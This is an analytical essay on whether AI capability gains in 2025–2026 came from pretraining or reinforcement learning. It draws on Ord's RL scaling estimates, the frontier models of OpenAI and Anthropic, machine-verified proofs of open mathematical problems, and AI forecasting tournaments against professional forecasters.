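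So RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as longer reasoning does. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, and Ord cites two estimates that matching one such jump would take about a thousand times as much reasoning. That is three tenfold increases, so RL would need six, or a million times as much compute. This is out of reach if RL already takes half of all training compute. Ord calculates that for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace every processor in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

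Ord calls this an educated guess, and the University of Oxford's record lists the work as not peer reviewed (*How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, 2025). Because he multiplies exponents, the result is very sensitive to the slopes. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold steps as reasoning instead of twice as many, the result would fall from 1,000,000 to about 32,000. The slope for RL comes from one contest and one company's models.

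The comparison with longer reasoning has another weakness. It converts a gain from RL into the number of extra tokens that would produce the same score, which assumes that extra tokens could produce it. If the old model levels off at 60 per cent however long it reasons, and more RL would let it reach 80, no number of extra tokens would match that gain. Raising the score at which the model levels off may be the main reason to do more RL.

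Ord explains the poor returns partly by how little a model can learn from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) sets out the calculation. In pretraining, every token is a small lesson. Specifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and since a well-trained network can already half guess what comes next, each new token teaches it at most about 3 bits. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, that result carries

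H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is one half and only 0.08 when *p* is 1 per cent. The model therefore gets at most 0.0001 bits per token it writes, and a hundred times less if an attempt takes a million tokens, as attempts at long software tasks may.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. One bit about whether a proof works can also be more useful than thousands of bits about the wording of an internet comment. R1-Zero's RL used less than 4% as much compute as its pretraining, and Ord agrees that reasoning models trained this way improved dramatically.

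The calculation also doesn't by itself explain the shallower slope. If RL always delivered a ten-thousandth as much information per operation, the curve of scores against the logarithm of compute would shift right by four factors of ten but keep the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, the inefficiency has to get worse as training goes on, which may happen because models tend to write longer attempts as RL proceeds. If the length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, *n* steps take compute proportional to *n*², so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope, though developers could partly fix this by limiting the length of attempts.

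Ord fits neither camp. He expects something close to the practical ceiling: a model that learns from human text will slow down at the top of the human range, where it has no better technique to copy. He grants that RL has often passed through the human range without slowing. But he thinks that RL on language models is too expensive to scale much further and that it produces narrow skills, while pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted. If he is right about all of this, neither pretraining nor RL can sustain progress on its own for long.

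### The forecast against the record of 2026

In October 2025, Ord expected that companies could increase RL compute about tenfold once more and get another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5. After that, he thought, scaling RL further would require much larger increases in total compute. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 0.01, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 units, a factor of 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

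Progress did not slow in the following year, at least on the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after models reach the maximum score on individual tests. Epoch AI's tables list o1 at about 142 in December 2024 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, and its September 2026 page on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is equivalent to about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch's figure of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024.

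This is evidence against the most pessimistic suggestion in Ord's essay, that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about his forecast, because the index measures a model's performance regardless of what produced it, and Ord had allowed for one more round of RL and for continued gains from longer reasoning. To test the forecast properly, we would need to know how much RL each 2026 model received and how its scores changed at a fixed reasoning length.

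Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 provide a small test of whether RL still improves a model once it makes up most of the training cost. Both were built from the same pretrained model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. By Cursor's own figures, Composer 2.5 gained 7.6 points over Composer 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, 6.1 on a multilingual programming test and 11 on Cursor's own benchmark. It came within 2 points of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on all three. So further training on an unchanged base still produced clear gains in coding. However, Cursor had not paid for the original pretraining, which made it easier to spend heavily on later training, and it does not say how much RL compute increased between the two models.

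Cursor has since gone back to pretraining and, with SpaceXAI, is training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute. OpenAI had already returned to pretraining for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Ord had written that the scaling of pretraining had stalled, but the stall turned out to be temporary. Still, a return to pretraining is what one might expect if he was right about costs, because once RL becomes expensive, it makes more sense to spend money on a stronger base model. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with small chess models, however, the best share of compute for RL rose as budgets grew. Both could be true if companies had increased RL so quickly that pretraining had fallen behind.

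### OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o. They conclude that 18 months of improvement came entirely from post-training, particularly RL. If so, this is close to an ideal experiment, because pretraining stayed fixed while everything else could change.

OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed it. The closest support comes from reports about GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that the models in between, including GPT-5, did not have a fully new base. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Spud "a new pre-train". Neither report identifies GPT-4o as the base of the earlier models. The phrase "fully retrained" also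 leaves open the possibility that those models were partially retrained, through continued next-token prediction on new data.

Kourabi and Patel themselves say that OpenAI feeds data from its various projects into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, and that this improves performance across the board. The models after o1 may therefore have shared a base and still gained from more imitation. They also differed in reasoning length. Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that o3 does about as well as o1 would with three times as many tokens, and that GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3. He guesses from this pattern that GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI has not published a figure.

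OpenAI's flagship models gained about 8 points on Epoch's index between o1 and GPT-5, apparently without any larger pretraining. If the report is broadly right, this gain counts against the claim that pretraining alone suffices. It is less help in deciding between a practical ceiling and the view of pretraining as a foundation. A believer in the ceiling would say that OpenAI turned to experience because text had stopped producing gains. Kourabi and Patel give a more ordinary reason, which is that OpenAI had problems with its pretraining and has since fixed them. They add that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google still gained significantly from larger pretraining.

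The human design work behind RL has become an industry. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. A working copy of a website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Contractors with professional training design tasks, write model solutions and draw up marking schemes. In the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel says that human expert data underlies most of today's progress, though this is his intuition rather than a measurement. When a lawyer writes a marking scheme before any client has acted on the advice, the scheme is close to what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, so gains from this kind of RL are only partly evidence for learning from consequences.

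### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it publicly because of its ability to attack software. The model scored well above the company's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the figures, which come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. This version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Anthropic's graph shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later, a gain that had taken earlier models about six months.

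The size of the speedup depends on where one puts the bend in the trend line. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's rate of progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Only a few models come after either bend, so the slopes are weak evidence of a lasting change, but Mythos Preview was clearly above the trend line.

Anthropic attributes the gains to human research and says AI assistance did not play a significant part. It keeps the details secret, so it is unclear whether the research was on pretraining or RL.

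In *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before the announcement, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) expected larger or better pretraining to account for a substantial part of the gains in the new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. He presents this as a best guess, and his compute estimate, based on Anthropic's supply of chips, is also a guess. One large data centre could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month at full speed. A third of it, running for three months at 30 per cent efficiency, would give about 5 × 10²⁶, half his original figure. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that even the original figure would be roughly on the long-run trend for the largest training runs. Compute can therefore explain a jump above the trend only if Anthropic's earlier models had used less than the trend suggests, or if the company used its compute better.

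The opposite explanation is that practice through RL brought the dramatic improvement in attacking software, which Mythos Preview does best, while the larger base brought a moderate improvement in most areas. Attacking software is nearly ideal for RL because the supply of programs to practise on is vast and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the tools for training models on code and could have extended them to attacks, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it trained Mythos Preview this way.

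If pretraining produced most of the gains, they should be broad and extend to skills that RL improves little, as Greenblatt expected. A smaller or older base model should also fail to catch up when given the same RL training. If RL produced most of the gains, other developers should be able to match the attacks with existing base models once they build similar training exercises. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. Both explanations allow for this result, because GPT-5.5 also had a new base model. An equal score from a model built on a 2024 base would be much stronger evidence for the RL explanation.

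Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, provides better evidence. It fell back on the old trend line. If a new RL method had caused Mythos Preview's jump on the index, Anthropic could have applied it to the smaller Opus model too, and Opus 4.7 should also have risen above the line. This modestly favours the larger base model as the cause. However, the training of Opus 4.7 may have begun before the method was ready, or Anthropic may have chosen not to teach a widely available model to attack software. Pretraining could also have raised the overall index while RL improved the skill at attacks.

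Greenblatt expects better pretraining to have a moderate multiplying effect on RL, which brings back the problem of joint points. If a larger base made practice at attacking software much more productive, both explanations would be partly right, and the share for each would depend on which was counted first. Anthropic could narrow this down by training two more models, one with the Opus 4.6 base and Mythos Preview's RL, and one with the Mythos Preview base and Opus 4.6's RL. Together with the two existing models, these would provide all four scores in the invented example, but the extra training runs would produce nothing to sell.

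If the larger base model was the main cause, the jump is evidence against a practical ceiling, because scaled-up pretraining still gives large gains in models near or above expert level at some tasks. The strength of that evidence depends on what the pretraining data contained. Kourabi and Patel say that developers save the records of earlier RL runs and reuse them in later stages of training, including mid-training. A model that learns to predict those records is still imitating, but some of what it imitates is another model's experience. The more of these records a base model is trained on, the less a gain from better pretraining shows about learning from human text.

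## Mathematics, where answers and proofs can be checked

It is hard to trace a frontier model's gains to one stage of training, but in mathematics outsiders can at least establish how far the gains reach, because a program can check a proof line by line. If systems that start from human text stop improving near expert level, they should come to prove most of what mathematicians have already proved and very little else.

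The checking program is usually Lean, a language in which people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small core called the kernel checks every step against a few logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a false proof that gets past a bug in one version will probably fail in another. Lean accepts any proof whose logic holds, however strange, so a system that trains against it can learn strategies that no human rater would have rewarded.

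### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof uses Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. A position is the list of statements still to prove. A move is a line of Lean code, which might split a statement into two cases or apply a known theorem. Lean then returns the statements that remain, and the system wins when none are left. A neural network suggests moves, a search tries them out, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes the moves that led to complete proofs more likely.

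AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand human proofs, but it needed far more problems to practise on. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Google's Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then had to find the proofs itself. The translator succeeded on only about 60 per cent of first attempts, but this probably did little harm, because the system can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, whereas a wrong worked solution would have taught it a mistake.

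AlphaProof's training produced about a hundred million further proofs, a thousand for every human proof it started with. For difficult problems, AlphaProof also generated many related variants and practised on them before returning to the original problem, according to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof*.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, which met the silver-medal standard and was one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved, according to Engineer News (2026). The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some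 solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof found its proofs through practice, which supports Silver and Sutton's use of it as an example of learning from experience. But people wrote the problems it practised on, and a pretrained language model translated them into Lean.

### Gold medals for proofs in ordinary language

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language. Both solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit. Olympiad coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs.

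Neither company disclosed much about training. OpenAI credited general-purpose RL and longer reasoning, and said it had not built the system specifically for the contest. Google DeepMind said it had applied new RL methods to data that included theorem proving. It had also given the model a collection of good solutions and some general hints, so this system used additional human examples as well as RL.

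The companies did not explain how they graded written proofs during training, and Lean cannot check a proof written in ordinary language. If people or other models did the grading, the systems learned partly from judgement. If the reward came only from final answers, the skill of finding answers carried over to writing proofs, which is the kind of generalisation Amodei expects. Either way, the gold medals are only a small step beyond tasks that can be checked fully automatically, because experts can usually agree on whether an Olympiad proof is right.

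### Scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of the set. The corrections could not account for most of that rise.

Tier 4 scores will now flatten, as they do on any exam with a maximum mark. A simple formula shows how quickly. Suppose a system of ability *a* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability

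*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))),

and every problem in a test has difficulty 5. A system whose ability rises in equal steps from 5 to 7, 9 and 11 will score 50, 88, 98 and 99.8 per cent. The first step adds 38 points and the last fewer than 2, although the system improved by the same amount each time. Errors in the answer key make this worse. If one answer in ten is wrong, a faultless system will level off at 90 per cent, and people could easily mistake that for the limit of its ability.

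A perfect score also shows only that the system can solve each problem as well as the person who wrote it. No single mathematician could do this across so many specialities, but it demonstrates breadth, which both camps have long agreed language models have.

Open problems have no such limit, since Lean can confirm a proof that nobody knew before. If a system plateaued at expert level, then as compute grew it would solve more of the problems that experts had solved, but still almost none of those that experts had tried and failed to solve. Failure on any one open problem is weak evidence of a plateau, because experts have failed to solve it too.

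Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two within the budget. That is a low score, but if models plateau at expert level, they should solve almost none. The set's main advantage is that Epoch fixed the list and the budget in advance, so the 66 failures count as evidence as well as the two successes.

### Problems that nobody had solved

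Larger results arrived in the autumn of 2026, with less orderly records of what the systems had tried.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that the speed of such a flow can become infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model produced the proof in 88 hours. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost of computing the solution at $6 million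 to $10 million.

The proof lets an outside force push the fluid, which the official problem allows. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as "apparently" settled and the evaluation as "deliberately unhurried". Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports a newer claim by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic that a flow can break down with no outside force.

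On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Within a day it withdrew three, because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, according to repository figures cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

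On 26 October OpenAI claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the right problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released.

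Then on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It implies that the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to a known estimate, and many published theorems assume it is true.

Checking had reached this stage by late November 2026:

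| Claim | Machine check | Check by people | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with an outside force | The Lean code compiles | Specialists believe it is correct; Clay has not awarded the prize | NPR; Clay Mathematics Institute |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean versions of about 42% of main results | Piecemeal; experts have found errors | Infobae |
| Soundness of Yang–Mills theory | About 1 million lines of Lean | Five physicists confirmed that the code matches the problem | Mint |
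| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers accept it | Specialists confirmed the statement; nobody has read the whole proof | Hindustan Times |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown without an outside force | Not fully checkable until the team releases a data file | Nobody outside the team | Hindustan Times |

### How much a Lean check establishes

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the problem mathematicians care about, because an error in a definition could make the coded version of a famous problem easy to prove.

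*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how specialists guarded against this. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The specialists used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers, some from third parties, accepted an exported copy of the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. An error is still conceivable, but this is stronger assurance than most long human proofs receive.

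According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the argument in the company's paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore probably holds, but readers of the paper cannot assume that Lean has checked its argument.

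The manuscripts without a Lean version deserve more caution. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he expects errors in some proofs, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. A count of 722 manuscripts, or even of 372 groups, is a poor measure of how much important mathematics the model has done.

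The release is also a poor measure of how often the model succeeds. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 groups of results equal about 9 per cent of the number of problems, but this is not a success rate, because OpenAI left out lesser results and a group can contain more than one result. Several mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself. If it did, it may have chosen questions it could answer. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make the release more like Epoch's fixed list.

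### How far past the experts

A system can solve an open problem by putting in more hours than the people who tried before, even if it is not a better mathematician than they were. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. An agent-hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's hour, but people have given very few problems that much concentrated attention.

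The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, similarly saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme, only great complexity. He told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

The model also had a human approach to follow in its Navier–Stokes proof. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the proof's strategy as closely related to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng suggested. Buckmaster and Alpöge were close to a result of their own. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI, or its agents, knew more of the pair's unpublished approach than the company admits. OpenAI denies using their work. If Buckmaster is right, the model deserves less credit for choosing its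 approach, although it still had to complete a proof that nobody else had completed.

These two proofs therefore look like a very strong version of what Abreu and colleagues call skill generalization, in which a system combines material from several sources to reach conclusions that no single source had reached. The proofs exceed what experts had achieved, but they do not show whether the systems can succeed without a human programme to extend. Witten believes that the second half of the Yang–Mills problem has no comparable starting point, and guesses that a solution is far off. A proof of that half would be much harder to explain as the result of more hours spent working on human ideas. If such problems stay open for many years while systems keep finishing programmes that people left incomplete, that would suggest that the supply of human ideas sets a ceiling somewhat above the level of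 the experts.

The Riemann hypothesis is harder to place. Mathematicians had worked on it for 167 years, so it probably didn't remain open simply for lack of effort. But Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain avenues, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), so the result is evidence about a strong mathematician working with a model. He gives the model much of the credit, writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also admits that he does not yet understand all of the arguments. Until someone does, it will be hard to judge how many of the ideas are new.

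### Which view expected this

The record in mathematics is strong evidence against the view that all systems built on human text will level off near the best mathematicians. Within about two years, systems went from a silver-medal standard in a competition for school students to proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, some despite great effort.

Silver and Sutton did not expect these results. Their claim was about imitation alone, and none of these systems learned only by imitation. AlphaProof and both gold-medal systems used RL. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how they trained the models behind the 2026 results, but RL on checkable mathematics and code, which Silver and Sutton recommended, is now a normal part of building such models.

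Amodei and Patel also expected success, since they think RL works well on a base that has learned from text. If superhuman mathematics had a probability of 0.7 under the practical-ceiling version and 0.8 under the foundation version, achieving it would multiply the odds in favour of the foundation version by only 1.14. Repeated-sampling tests address whether the RL added new abilities or made existing ones reliable, which a finished proof does not show.

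The results are stronger evidence against Sutton's more extreme claim, that starting from human knowledge always turns out to be a handicap in practice. The language models behind the 2026 results were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which has not yet visibly held them back. But no system trained without human mathematics has competed with them, so nobody knows whether one would have done better with the same compute.

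### Sutton's exemption for mathematics

When Patel raised the Olympiad gold medals in September 2025, Sutton replied that mathematics is different from the physical world, where the consequences of an action have to be learned. He called mathematics more computational and "more like standard planning". He added that the models are in some way given the goal of finding a proof, whereas he thinks language models otherwise lack goals.

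An exemption made only after a contrary result can protect a theory from ever being proved wrong, so the dates matter. Sutton made this one two months after the gold medals, in reply to a question about them. Earlier that year, Silver and Sutton had grouped mathematics with coding and science as fields where human data was running out, and had used AlphaProof to illustrate learning from experience in general. The exemption therefore doesn't show that Sutton foresaw the medals. But he stated it a year before the Navier–Stokes proof, so for the 2026 results it counts as a prediction, or at least as fair warning that success in mathematics would not change his mind.

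Reinforcement learning distinguished planning from learning long before this dispute. Planning means working out good actions from a model of the environment that one already has, and learning means finding out from experience how the environment behaves. In about 1990, Sutton built a method called Dyna that combines the two. A mathematician's environment is a set of axioms and rules of inference. Lean can calculate the result of any step exactly, whereas nobody can calculate from first principles how a patient will respond to a new drug.

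Exempting mathematics also weakens some of his side's evidence. If success in mathematics reveals little about learning from the world because the rules are known, the same is true of AlphaZero's success in chess and Go, where it was also given the rules. AlphaProof would then be no better an example of learning about reality than the language models that have since solved open problems. Silver and Sutton partly concede this when they write that the game-playing systems never moved from simulation to reality.

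If the exemption kept growing, it would only protect Sutton's view from contrary evidence. Programming is the obvious test, because a computer executes code by fixed rules and one could call that planning too. Sutton should therefore say in advance which fields are exempt. On the narrow reading, his view predicts that models that began with human text will do badly compared with systems that learn from experience wherever the consequences of an action have to be discovered by observation. That prediction could prove false, but the results in mathematics don't test it.

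### What a base model would have to do

A base model that had never undergone RL could distinguish between the views in a way that the 2026 systems cannot, but it would have to prove theorems that the people whose writing it learned from had been unable to prove.

The first requirement is training text that contains no writing by models trained with RL. OpenAI's manuscripts and much other writing by such models are now on the public internet, and a base model that learned from them would be imitating work that other models produced by learning from experience. Researchers could avoid this by using only text from before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. That cut-off would also provide test problems, because any open problem solved since then is known to be solvable, but its proof could not be in the training text.

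The next difficulty is the length of proofs. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole proof with probability 0.99^1000, or about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will succeed more than a third of the time. A base model might therefore be able to produce every idea a proof needs and still almost never finish it, while a little RL could raise its reliability enough to make it seem to have gained new mathematical ability. The test should therefore begin with problems that have short proofs.

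Researchers could also have Lean check each step, so that the model retries only an invalid step instead of the entire proof. Lean would still accept valid steps that don't help complete the proof, so the model would have to find the useful ones itself. Step-by-step checking gives the model a form of search, which also greatly improved the play of the chess network Allie when it could try out continuations. A defender of the ceiling could fairly object that such a system no longer relies on imitation alone. Researchers should report results with and without the step-by-step check, and compare them with those of an RL-trained copy of the same model given an equal total budget, including the RL training.

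If the base model proved several of these theorems without help from Lean along the way, there would be no in-principle ceiling in mathematics. For pretraining alone to suffice, the number of theorems proved would also have to keep rising as pretraining grew, and the RL-trained copy would have to gain little beyond reliability. If there were a practical ceiling, larger base models would prove few additional theorems, while spending the same money on RL would add many.

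## Forecasting, where the truth arrives later

Forecasting directly tests Sutton's claim that language models cannot predict what will happen in the world, and his exemption for mathematics does not cover it. When a model gives a probability that oil will cost more next month, no program can check the answer at the time. A month later, the forecast can be scored against the actual price, whatever anyone thought of the model's reasoning.

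Forecasting also allows comparison with superforecasters, an established group of people with outstanding records on questions of this kind. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

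### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)².

Someone who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Researchers average the scores over many questions.

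If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The last term is zero when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they really think. The other term remains however good they are, so on events with a true probability of 80 per cent, nobody can expect to score better than 0.16. A system whose scores level off near those of the best human forecasters may therefore have reached the limit of what anyone can predict. Nobody knows how close superforecasters are to that limit.

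The forecasting site Metaculus compares two teams by scoring each question as 100 × ln(*a*/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that the first and second teams gave to the actual outcome. An average score of −20 means that the first team typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the second team did, and an average of −1 means about 1 per cent less.

### The median, the best individuals and the crowd

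Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90 per cent chance, another gives it 50 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70 per cent, scores 0.09. In general,

(*p̄* − *o*)² = average of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² − variance of the *p*ᵢ,

where *p̄* is the average forecast. A crowd's average forecast always does at least as well as its typical member, although nobody in it has learned anything new. This is the mechanism that let chess models outplay their sources. A system can therefore beat the median entrant in a tournament just by averaging away noise. Beating a crowd of top forecasters is much harder, because the crowd has already removed most of its own noise.

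Language models overtook the general public at forecasting some time ago. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts its questions to both models and people. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median public forecast fell from second to 22nd on the leaderboard in the year to October 2025. The best language model then had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters.

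Whether a bot looks better or worse than most human forecasters can depend on which humans it is compared with. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own analyses, reports that a simple bot built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open seasonal contest. That put it in the top 3 per cent, but most entrants answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also placed 33rd, which is below the middle.

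More elaborate systems have done better. In the same spring Cup, people took the top two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. The contest had only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that luck played a large role. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the summer Cup, the first AI to win any season, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours, by his estimate, and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

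When several strong AIs enter a field of hundreds, one will sometimes win even if none is better than the best people. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best, as Hindustan Times points out. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares results like these to exhibition matches. The Cup shows that AIs can compete with the leading individuals in an open contest, but it does not test them against a crowd of the best forecasters.

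### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. Each season, it picks ten professional forecasters based on their past records and combines their answers, usually by taking the median. For the opposing team, it picks the ten bots that did best that season on questions the professionals didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen.

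| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | Not distinguishable from 0 (p = 0.94) |

The bots made no clear progress for a year and then nearly closed the gap with the Pros. In spring 2026, both teams answered 99 questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Pros scored higher on 64 per cent of them, but the bots often won by larger margins.

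Individual bots were further behind the Pros than teams of bots were. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer. Averaging explains part of the difference between the team and individual results, because a team's average forecast always scores better than its typical member, though it can easily score worse than its best one. The best spring bot scored −4.5 on its own against the Pro team, while small teams of bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots eventually lowered the score, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.1.

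Averaging cannot explain most of the progress, though. The best single bot of spring 2026 came much closer to the Pros than a team of ten bots had a year earlier. A single bot may combine several forecasts internally, but many of the earlier bots did too.

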